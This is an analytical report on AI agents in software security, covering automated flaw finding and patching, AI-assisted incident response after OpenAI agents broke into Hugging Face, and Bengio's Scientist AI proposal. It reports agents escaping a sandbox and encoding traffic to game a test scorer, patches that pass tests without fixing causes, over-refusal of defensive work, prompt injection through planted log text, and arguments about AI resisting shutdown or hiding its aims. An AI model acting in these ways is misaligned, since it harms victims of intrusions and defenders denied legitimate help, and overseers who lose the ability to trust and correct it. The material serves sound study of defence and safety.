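In *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), the New York security company Trail of Bits describes how its system, Buttercup, works. A user gives Buttercup a program's source code. Buttercup builds the program both normally and with sanitizers, extra checks that report memory errors as the program runs.

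Buttercup then searches for flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. A language model helps by writing inputs that random changes would rarely produce, such as a document in a complicated format. When an input causes a crash, Buttercup saves it as proof of the flaw and discards duplicates.

Buttercup sends the remaining proofs to a group of AI agents that work out the cause of each crash, choose an approach and write a patch. It then rebuilds the program with the patch and runs the proof again. If the patch doesn't stop the crash or breaks one of the program's other functions, an agent studies the failure and the group tries again. Once a patch passes, Buttercup stores it with the proof for the user.

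During the final, Buttercup made more than 100,000 requests to language models. No person could help it, so it had to decide when a patch was good enough to submit.

### Which parts need an agent

A passive model can do some of this work. Given a file of code, it can point to a suspicious function, explain what might go wrong and suggest a repair. Someone else has to run the program to find out whether the model is right.

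Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes trying both approaches. Mozilla's engineers first asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky parts of the Firefox code without running it. The models raised too many false alarms for the method to be practical on a large scale. Mozilla later used a harness in which the model writes a test case, runs it and drops the idea if nothing happens. This worked much better, but Mozilla also credits improvements in the models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ability to run code added.

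The contest included a more direct but very small comparison, in which systems had to judge 13 warnings, five of them false. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's judgement got nine and ten right. Two others answered when they had a working proof that matched the warning, and all eight of their verdicts were correct. But a system that waits for a proof can't dismiss a false warning. The winning system also relied on proofs, and it wrongly matched proofs to two of the false warnings.

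Searching for flaws seems to need less agency than one might expect. One team relied on conventional fuzzing and used language models only for supporting tasks such as suggesting inputs. It earned the second-highest score for proofs, 70.1 points against the winner's 79.6. The system that gave its models the most freedom scored 54.3, but it stopped earning points partway through, so the gap is weak evidence for comparing the two approaches.

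Zhang and colleagues also tried conventional fuzzing alone, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow strict rules. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models. A fixed program that calls a passive model for ideas could therefore do a good part of the search. Repair is harder to script, because what to try next depends on why the last patch failed.

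An agent doing this work needs tools and many attempts, but very little standing authority. Mozilla ran each job on a temporary virtual machine, told the agent which file to search, and had it write its findings to a storage folder. The agent didn't need access to email or payments, and Mozilla's engineers decided what went into Firefox. A wrong answer in this set-up wastes a reviewer's time, whereas Replit's agent had enough access to wipe a live database. However, the isolation has to hold. OpenAI's agents were also working in a sandbox, looking for ways to exploit software flaws, when they got out and attacked Hugging Face.

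### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

An agent can retest its own patch, but the tests don't catch every bad patch. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code and to a minimal patching agent taken from the winning team's system. Experts then read the patches that passed all the automatic checks, and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the minimal agent (46%).

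Some of the patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause. For example, an agent might limit how many times an endless loop could repeat. One patch made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

The two highest-placed systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. Even at those rates, a maintainer who accepted ten patches without reading them would let in about two bad ones. These results come from models available in 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. But a project's own tests cover only what its developers thought to test, so better scores on those tests would not prove that newer models make fewer of these mistakes.

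### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is the clearest example of what this work can do for a large program. Mozilla fixed between 20 and 30 security bugs a month during 2025, and 423 in April 2026.

Anthropic's agents had already reported 22 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla repaired in February. According to SC Media, the first took Claude 20 minutes to find, and each report came with a small test case that let Mozilla's staff reproduce the problem quickly. Mozilla then built its own harness and later ran it with Claude Mythos Preview. That model found 271 of the bugs fixed in April, all in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 using both agents and older methods.

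Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger them. One had been in the browser for 20 years. Another appeared only when a table had more than 65,535 rows, and years of fuzzing had missed it.

An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws like these 180 to take over someone's computer, because Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox. Mozilla also rates bugs by the kind of crash they cause. It generally doesn't check whether anyone could exploit them, because it prefers to spend the time on repairs.

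More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla has a paid security team, but many of the programs that other software depends on don't.

### From suspicion to installed repair

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, to search their own software for flaws before such models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

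Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself, and publishes running totals. The table gives the figures from Anthropic (2026) for 2 November.

| Stage | Number | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude caused a crash or suspected a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm checked the finding |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm agreed that the flaw was real |
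| Reported | 5,087 | The program's maintainers received a report |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a repair |
| Installed | Unknown | Users have updated to the repaired version |

The 94% confirmation rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may contain false alarms. Claude also tends to exaggerate severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical, and confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as that serious.

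Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% on 22 May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to 4,458. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, a little over three a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to patch the remaining flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

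That estimate is rough because maintainers may decide that many of the flaws aren't worth fixing, and they sometimes repair one without announcing it. Anthropic also removed duplicates from the November totals, as it explains in *About this dashboard* (2026), so the totals for the two dates aren't strictly comparable.

Outsiders can check only part of this record. VulnCheck, a security vendor, complained in June that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while its dashboard listed 27 repaired flaws. Anthropic usually withholds details until maintainers have had time to respond. By November it had named many more flaws, including some in Linux, OpenSSL and LibreOffice.

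OpenAI has a similar tool, Codex Security. In a 30-day trial it scanned 1.2 million changes to code and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits*. These are counts of findings, so they are comparable at best to the early rows of Anthropic's table. In June OpenAI started a programme with Trail of Bits, *Patch the Planet* (2026), in which security engineers review the findings and help write the patches. Google has been involved for longer through OSS-Fuzz, its project for fuzzing open-source software. The contest drew its programs from OSS-Fuzz, and Buttercup's search engine builds on it.

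### The burden on maintainers

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that people sent the project so many worthless AI-written reports during 2025 that it stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026. Anyone can produce such a report without an agent, by asking a chatbot to find a problem in some code. The volunteer who receives it may need hours to show that it is wrong.

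By March the worthless reports had mostly stopped, and good ones were arriving faster than the team could comfortably handle. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg in May as saying that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. They were long, detailed and usually credible. Stenberg was working more than ever, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

Agents that test their findings thus seem to have reduced the time maintainers waste on false reports, but their true reports create work that somebody ought to do. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average.

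The proportion of real vulnerabilities also varies a great deal between projects. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that a Mythos scan of curl produced five findings, of which Stenberg's team confirmed one as a vulnerability and dismissed three as false alarms. In another batch of 45 AI findings, Stenberg (2026) counted 36 as ordinary bugs and about 11% as vulnerabilities. One finding included a recommended change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

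These results look much worse than Anthropic's 94%, but five findings are too few to give a reliable rate, and curl's developers had already searched their code unusually hard. They also judged whether each finding was a security problem for curl, which is a stricter test than whether the flaw exists. Stenberg still uses AI reviewers, and writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that they "help us, they don’t replace us".

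Companies seem to patch their own code faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic had recorded by November. The companies' flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who does the repairs. Open-source projects usually depend on volunteers, who also have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw.

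### Whether attackers or defenders gain

An agent that proves a flaw exists does part of an attacker's work. Buttercup proves flaws with inputs that make a program fail, and a skilled attacker may be able to turn such an input into a working exploit. Mythos Preview, which found the Firefox bugs, also completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

Mozilla argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Tsai, 2026). Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, says in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* that the defects are finite and that defenders can find them all. Mozilla adds that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen, so it doesn't expect AI to uncover kinds of flaws that people can't understand.

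Defenders have some advantages. A company can search its code before releasing it, when no attacker has a copy. It has its own tests and design notes, and engineers who know what the program is meant to do. It can also change the code, which an attacker can't do. Restricted access to Mythos Preview also gave some defenders a head start.

Much of this is weaker for open-source software already in use, because an attacker can read the same code and run the same kind of harness on it. The attacker also needs only enough flaws to get in, while the defender has to repair every flaw that matters.

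A rough calculation shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 60. If their searches are independent and defenders repair everything they find, attackers are left with 24 usable flaws (60 × 0.4). If both sides find the same 60, attackers are left with none. But if defenders have repaired only 12% of what they found, as in Anthropic's November figures, attackers can still use about 53 of those 60 (60 × 0.88). Better searching then does little for defenders until they can repair faster.

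Anthropic accepts that this period is dangerous. It expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much safer eventually, but warns that attackers can exploit flaws while developers are still writing patches and users are still installing them. Releasing a patch can also draw attention to the flaw it repairs. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Some of the criminal campaigns of 2026 exploited known flaws that organisations had not repaired.

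The evidence doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. The Firefox figures show that a well-staffed project can repair hundreds of flaws in a month, and Anthropic's totals suggest that many volunteer projects can't keep up. Neither measures how many attacks the repairs prevented. To measure that, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit flaws before users install the patch, and whether that has changed since these models appeared. If Holley is right that the flaws are finite, the number that agents find in Firefox should start to fall, even as the models improve.

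Some defences work without anyone finding each flaw. Security researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates that define how parts of the browser's own code behave. Mozilla made prototypes unchangeable by default instead of continuing to fix these cases one at a time. When its staff later read the logs of their AI agents, they found that the change had blocked many attempts to escape this way.

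## Detecting and reconstructing an attack: Hugging Face's defence, 2026

Some attackers will get in however quickly a company repairs flaws. The company then has to notice the intrusion, work out what the intruder did and stop the attack, often by searching more records than its staff could read. Hugging Face had to do this in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke in while looking for ways to cheat on a test. Hugging Face used AI for much of the detection and analysis, so the incident is also evidence in favour of agents.

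### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

Hugging Face's computers constantly record logins, network connections and the programs they run. A language model helps triage security alerts by separating those that need action from those that staff can dismiss. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the break-in when this system connected several suspicious signals.

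Later accounts suggest that the system worked less smoothly than that. SANS, a security training company, reports from a debriefing Hugging Face gave to security leaders that alerts arrived over a weekend with too low a severity, so nobody on call was paged. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's technical report by the IT firm noze, adds that several security tools had detected parts of the attack, but nothing combined those parts and raised the alarm while the attack was building. Rob T. Lee, SANS's former chief of research and a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation.

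The delay mattered because the agents worked through the weekend. According to noze's daily totals, Hugging Face later recovered 17,613 actions from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July, and about two thirds of them (11,569) took place on the Saturday and Sunday. The company shut the agents out on Monday. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal should reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Despite the delay, Hugging Face did notice the intrusion, unlike most known victims of such agents in 2026.

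### Seventeen thousand actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside system the agents used as a base. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read them.

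Hugging Face used analysis agents to reconstruct the order of events, identify the credentials the intruders had touched, extract indicators of compromise and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The intruding agents had encoded much of their traffic, so Hugging Face had to decode the logs as well as read them. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the company found after decoding them. Most of the intruders' actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but an investigator has to examine an action to learn that it failed. An attacker that can easily make thousands of failed attempts therefore creates more work for investigators.

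"Hours instead of days" is the company's own estimate, and nobody analysed the same logs by hand for comparison. The account of events is easier to check, because OpenAI and METR published reports a month later that used records from the attackers' side and described broadly the same intrusion. Logs of commands seem to be much better evidence of an intruder's actions than of its motives. Hugging Face inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that most of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

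The logs were also confusing. Lee writes that they contained the agents' monologues and pieces of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face's staff could not tell this code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. This was expensive, but they didn't have to work out whether each suspicious piece of code was a rootkit.

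People made the other important decisions too. They closed the flaws that had let the agents in, cut off the agents' access, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They also hired outside investigators and went to the police. Hugging Face does not describe its AI systems taking any of these steps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials, rebuilding and the AI-assisted timeline among the measures that worked.

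A passive model could probably have handled the triage, because an ordinary program can send each alert to a model and file the answer. The reconstruction is harder to do that way, because each search depends on what the last one found, and somebody has to run the code that decodes a message. An expert could have done it with a chatbot, but only at a person's pace.

### Models that refused to help

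Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face calls the situation an "asymmetry problem", since no usage policy restrained the attacker. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but does not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

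Hugging Face had not fully followed that advice itself. SANS reports that the team had not yet checked GLM-5.2 for hidden behaviour, which matters when a model reads a company's most sensitive records. Open-source models may also not always be available. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reports, from unnamed sources, that the US government was considering banning them at the time.

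OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, ran into the same obstacle in October. An attacker had entered a system the company was retiring and obtained access keys for AI services that customers had stored there. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that this affected 1.4% of users of OpenCode's Console service. One customer put his losses at $1,700, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026).

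Dax Raad, a co-founder, said the attackers kept trying to get in for 48 hours, so his team ran defensive agents the whole time. SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, which follows a report by Axios, says commercial models helped with the investigation until it reached code that might be malicious, then refused. The team could continue after OpenAI accepted it into Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives verified defenders access to less restricted models.

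The best measurements of such refusals come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,390 requests that students made while defending computers in a college contest. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, if answers too vague to use count as refusals. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to harden a system, or make it more difficult to attack. None of the models refused to analyse logs, although Hugging Face met refusals for that work. One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face's logs contained the attack code itself. Developers have also tightened their safeguards since 2024, as their models have become better at hacking.

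Telling models that the work was authorised made them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rephrased the same requests without the statement, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

Claiming to be a defender is weak evidence of being one, since anyone can do it, as GTG-1002's operators did. A programme such as Daybreak Blue relies instead on checking who the customer is, which an attacker can't get around with a more convincing story. But a company that applies during an attack loses hours waiting, and a small company may not know that it needs to apply beforehand.

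Refusals affect both chatbots and agents, but Campbell and colleagues argue that they do more damage to agents, because a person can rephrase a refused question, whereas an agent might skip the step and still report that it has secured the system. This is plausible, but their tests covered only single questions and answers.

### Three claims for agents

Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, point to a worldwide shortage of almost four million security workers. They expect agents to monitor systems continuously, connect signals from different sources and begin containing an attack in near real time. This combines three claims, and the evidence that agents can read everything is much better than the evidence that they never stop watching or that they can respond before a person could.

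**Reading everything.** Hugging Face's investigation supports this claim for a single emergency. For everyday work, the most detailed independent evidence comes from the security operations centre of a large university, the team that watches its systems for intrusions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork there. Two researchers took jobs as analysts and built an agent to help with triage. Given an alert, it searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and person involved, and drafts a report. For the last four months, the researchers offered it to experienced colleagues, six of whom used it on the 108 alerts in the study.

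The analysts used some or all of the agent's draft in 98 cases (91%), but agreed with its verdict in only 72 (67%). When they disagreed, the agent had usually been too cautious. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious on its own but is a common student project. The analysts knew this from experience, but the agent had no tool for finding it out.

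In seven other cases, the agent labelled an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the other six to be matters of judgement. The agent also once invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst caught by asking where it had come from.

Wrongly dismissing an attack would be more serious, but the study provides little evidence about such errors. Its published counts imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. No independent expert rechecked the alerts, so it is unclear whether the agent was right every time or the analysts missed the same things it did.

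The three most frequent users thought the agent saved them roughly 30–50% of their time. One closed alerts in a median of 7.6 minutes and estimated that it took about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes, no faster than their estimate for complex alerts and slower than their estimate for routine ones. The measured times included interruptions, so they may understate the saving. But the analysts chose which alerts to give the agent, and the researchers were evaluating their own system.

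The agent's main contribution was collecting evidence. Analysts had been spending much of each shift copying values from one program into another, and little time judging what the evidence meant. A chatbot does less to reduce this copying. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, most often to have it explain commands (31%) or write and edit text (22%). This helps, but the analyst still has to find the command and paste it in.

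Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model could save effort and were easier to read.

Controlled tests of the whole task are only beginning to appear. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, which gives an agent one alert and makes it search a live log system for evidence before it decides. This is closer to an analyst's job than a test that hands over the relevant file, but it still uses recorded attacks. The paper calls reliable first-line triage by agents "largely underexplored". Many vendors sell products for this purpose, but Banstola and colleagues found little documentation of how the products work beyond marketing material.

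**Constant monitoring.** Hugging Face's triage ran all weekend but failed to get anyone to respond before Monday. Constant monitoring isn't unique to agents, since ordinary alarm systems also run day and night. Lazer and colleagues argue that an agent can do more with what it sees, such as remembering an odd login and then checking what the same account did elsewhere. This might have helped at Hugging Face, where each probe looked unimportant by itself. But unless someone had also corrected the severity settings, the agent's conclusion could have waited until Monday too.

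Decoy credentials, a cheaper measure, might have raised the alarm sooner. SANS recommends planting credentials that no legitimate user would try. An agent that tests everything it finds is likely to use one, and a simple program can then alert a person with very little chance of a false alarm. Hugging Face's team said it should have had such decoys. SANS expects that one would have caught the agents within an hour, but this is a guess.

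The evidence is weakest for the claim that an agent can respond before a person could. Banstola and colleagues' agent could not change anything, and Hugging Face's staff carried out the response themselves. In METR's timeline, the intruders took hours to get from running commands on one server to administrator access on several clusters. A person paged on Saturday afternoon might have stopped them in time.

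Faster attacks would give people less time to respond. SANS estimates that AI attackers gain privileges and move between systems about 47 times as fast as human attackers, though it bases this on its own analysis of other organisations' research and sells courses on the subject. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that a fast response is valuable, and defenders must also target the right machine.

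### Counting the alerts

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company records 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector then raises about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 10 are real.

| Stage | Hostile | Harmless | Total | Review at 5 minutes each |
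|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 | 8,333 hours |
| After the detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 84 hours |
| After AI triage | 8.9 | 50 | 59 | 5 hours |

Now suppose that an AI system sorts the alerts, dismissing 95% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. That leaves about 59 alerts, which take a person about five hours to review. But the system dismisses roughly one real attack every day.

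Whether this is a good trade depends on how many analysts the company has. Reviewing every alert would take more than ten analysts working eight-hour shifts. A company with three could review only 288 of the 1,010 alerts and, if it chose them at random, would find about three of the ten attacks. With AI triage, the three analysts could review all the remaining alerts and find about nine. A company with enough analysts to review every alert would save a lot of money but would miss an attack that its staff might have caught.

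The saving in the table is much larger than the 30–50% that the university's analysts reported, because they still looked at every alert they gave the agent. To reduce 84 hours to five, a company has to let the system dismiss about 950 alerts without anyone reading them. Keeping those alerts searchable can limit the harm from wrong dismissals, because an alert that looks harmless on Saturday morning may look suspicious once three others have arrived from the same account.

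The delay from the model is manageable. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) puts existing language-model triage at three to five seconds per alert. At four seconds each, a model would get through 1,010 alerts in a little over an hour. Reading all 100,000 events would take 111 hours, or about a day with five copies running in parallel, so it makes sense to run a detector that uses less compute first.

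The company might then let the system disconnect every machine that remains flagged. If each alert concerns a different machine, the system would stop about nine attacks a day without waiting for a person. It would also cut off about 50 harmless machines, because 85% of the remaining alerts are still false. The system is accurate enough to be very useful for sorting alerts, but far too inaccurate to be trusted with shutting down machines.

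A stricter rule for disconnection would help. Suppose a second check flags only 2% of the harmless machines and 80% of the hostile ones for disconnection. The system would then cut off about one harmless machine and seven hostile ones a day, and people would review the other 51 or so alerts. Whether one mistake a day is acceptable depends on the machine, since a student can wait twenty minutes for a laptop to reconnect but a hospital may not be able to wait that long for a patient monitor.

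### Reading, ranking and shutting down

An agent that only reads and ranks alerts needs very little authority over the systems it protects. Banstola and colleagues limited theirs to a fixed set of read-only functions. They point out that a failed run could waste an investigation but not change the systems the university depended on. An agent that isolates machines or revokes access needs the power to interrupt almost anyone's work. If it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over, it can do the kind of damage it is supposed to prevent.

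The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, from May 2026, recommends AI for defence but sets similar limits on what it should do alone. It suggests using AI to triage alerts, connect evidence and propose ways to contain an attack. For busy periods, it also suggests letting AI carry out several prepared response plans at once, at machine speed. But it recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system, and says AI should act alone only when the action is narrow, approved beforehand and reversible.

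These rules conflict slightly, because disconnecting a machine always changes the state of a system. People can reconcile them by deciding in advance which disconnections are minor. A company might let an agent isolate an ordinary laptop for half an hour, but require a person's approval before it touches a payment server or revokes an administrator's access. The agent can then act quickly where a mistake would do little harm. Its response will be slower where an attack would do the most harm, so the company also needs someone on call to respond to approval requests.

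On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. In the same statement, it warned that agents with tools and privileges can be manipulated through prompt injection, behave deceptively or cause failures that spread between systems. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy only as their confidence grows. Read-only triage is a natural first use.

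However, this doesn't fit the Five Eyes advice to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Security logs are among the most sensitive records a company has, because they can reveal who did what, which machines are vulnerable and sometimes working passwords. Running the model on the organisation's own computers, as Hugging Face and the university did, deals with part of this concern.

The agency's case for defensive AI rests on expert judgement. Its example of a security centre that gradually learns to trust its AI is imagined and includes no measurements. The agency seems aware of this gap, because it tells buyers to ask vendors for results from real operations and to test products in their own environment.

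### Text planted in the logs

Attackers can write some of the text in a defender's logs, such as the username in a login attempt or the name of an uploaded file. They could use these fields for indirect prompt injection, for example by adding a sentence that describes the activity as an approved security test. Both the Australian guidance and *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* list prompt injection among the risks of using language models on security data.

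The calculation above assumes that triage misses 10% of attacks, regardless of the attacker. An attacker who finds wording that tends to make the model classify an attack as harmless could evade triage much more often. If the wording worked 90% of the time and every attacker used it, only about one attack a day would reach an analyst instead of nine. The daily workload would barely change, so the company might not notice the drop.

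If the system can also disconnect machines, an attacker might instead plant text that makes healthy servers look infected, which could cause the company to shut them down itself. The attacker would only need to get the right words into the servers' logs, without breaking into the servers. A limit on how many machines the system may disconnect in an hour would contain the damage, but it would also slow the response to a real attack on many machines.

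An agent with read-only access can still leak data. The university's agent could read internal logs, read material that outsiders had influenced, and send queries to outside services, including a web search. Willison considers these three capabilities dangerous in combination. In principle, a planted instruction could make such an agent put an internal name or a password into a search query. The agent's fixed functions and input checks make this harder, but Banstola and colleagues did not report testing it against planted text.

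A company can reduce these risks with rules that the model cannot change. Certain alerts, such as a new administrator account, could always go to a person, whatever the model concludes. The agent's web searches could accept only addresses and file fingerprints, not free text. Analysts can also check the evidence for themselves, as the university's staff insisted on doing. They largely ignored the agent until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted, because it could invent text but not screenshots. But a screenshot proves only that a record exists, so it will be just as misleading if an attacker wrote the record.

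## Doing without agents: the Scientist AI proposal

The university's triage agent could read logs but couldn't change anything, which limited the damage from its mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, wants to go further and build highly capable systems that have no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that capable agents could escape human control, and propose a non-agentic alternative called Scientist AI. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that he rejects the idea that people must accept agents to get the benefits of AI.

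### From goals to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues think an AI system could escape control only if it had intelligence, goals and the means to act. A completely paralysed person may be brilliant but can't change anything. A chess program has the goal of winning, but it can only move pieces.

Their argument starts with how hard it is to give an AI the goal its developers intend. Developers can reward the wrong thing. For example, a system told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases could, in principle, succeed by ending all life. Even when the reward is right, the system may learn a different goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. A language model may also pick up goals by imitation, since it learned from text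 written by people, who have goals.

An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. It could therefore resist being switched off without hating people or fearing death. It could also take control of whatever gives it rewards, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking that control back.

People can switch off a weak system that resists, but a more capable one might hide its aims until it was too late to stop it. Some people hope for a deal that suits both humans and AI, but Bengio and colleagues expect such a deal to last only while neither side could be sure of winning a conflict. They compare advanced AI to an invasive species, because companies are designing it to do work that people do now.

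They don't claim to know how likely this is. They argue for caution because the harm could include human extinction, and because in recent surveys many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligent AI above 10%.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the first step of the argument, since OpenAI's agents broke into the company while pursuing a test result. It gives little support to the claim about self-preservation, because several of those agents accepted that their runs would end. This doesn't refute Bengio and colleagues, because their argument is about much more capable systems, but that also makes the argument hard to test before the danger arrives.

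### Theories and answers

If dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and means, removing any one should prevent most of the danger. Bengio and colleagues keep the intelligence but remove the goals and sharply limit the means, in case one of these restrictions fails.

In the Scientist AI proposal, a goal is a preference for one outcome over another. Scientist AI is meant to have none, like a weather forecaster who tries to be right about rain without wanting it to rain. It returns only probabilities, and the evidence should determine a single correct probability for each question, which leaves the system no room to choose an answer for the effects it would have. It also keeps no memory between questions.

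The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. If D is the data, T a theory, X a question and Y a possible answer, then the probability of Y is an average over all the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and has a short description. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of theories that contain a hidden agenda, because an agenda takes extra bits to describe.

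Averaging across theories makes Scientist AI cautious. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts that an action is harmless and the other predicts a 40% chance of harm. Scientist AI would report a 20% risk, while a system that settled on the first theory would report none.

No computer can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average across them, and it may miss a theory altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. If the network misses the theory that predicts harm, the system will confidently underestimate the risk.

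Scientist AI also has to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". A standard language model learns to continue text the way a person would, whereas Scientist AI should try to explain why somebody wrote the text. If an email says that a supplier has changed banks, the system records that the claim was made, then considers possible causes, including fraud. This could help against prompt injection, because the system would treat an instruction in an email as more text to explain. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, expect partial protection but leave it to future work.

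### Could training create a hidden goal?

A system built only to answer questions might still acquire a goal by accident. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces the problem in current models to training them to please, which teaches them to produce answers for their effects on people. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore forbids any training signal based on what happens after someone uses an answer, a restriction it calls consequence invariance. Developers may score a forecast against fixed data, but they may not favor one version of the system because its forecasts led to events they liked.

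It then gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

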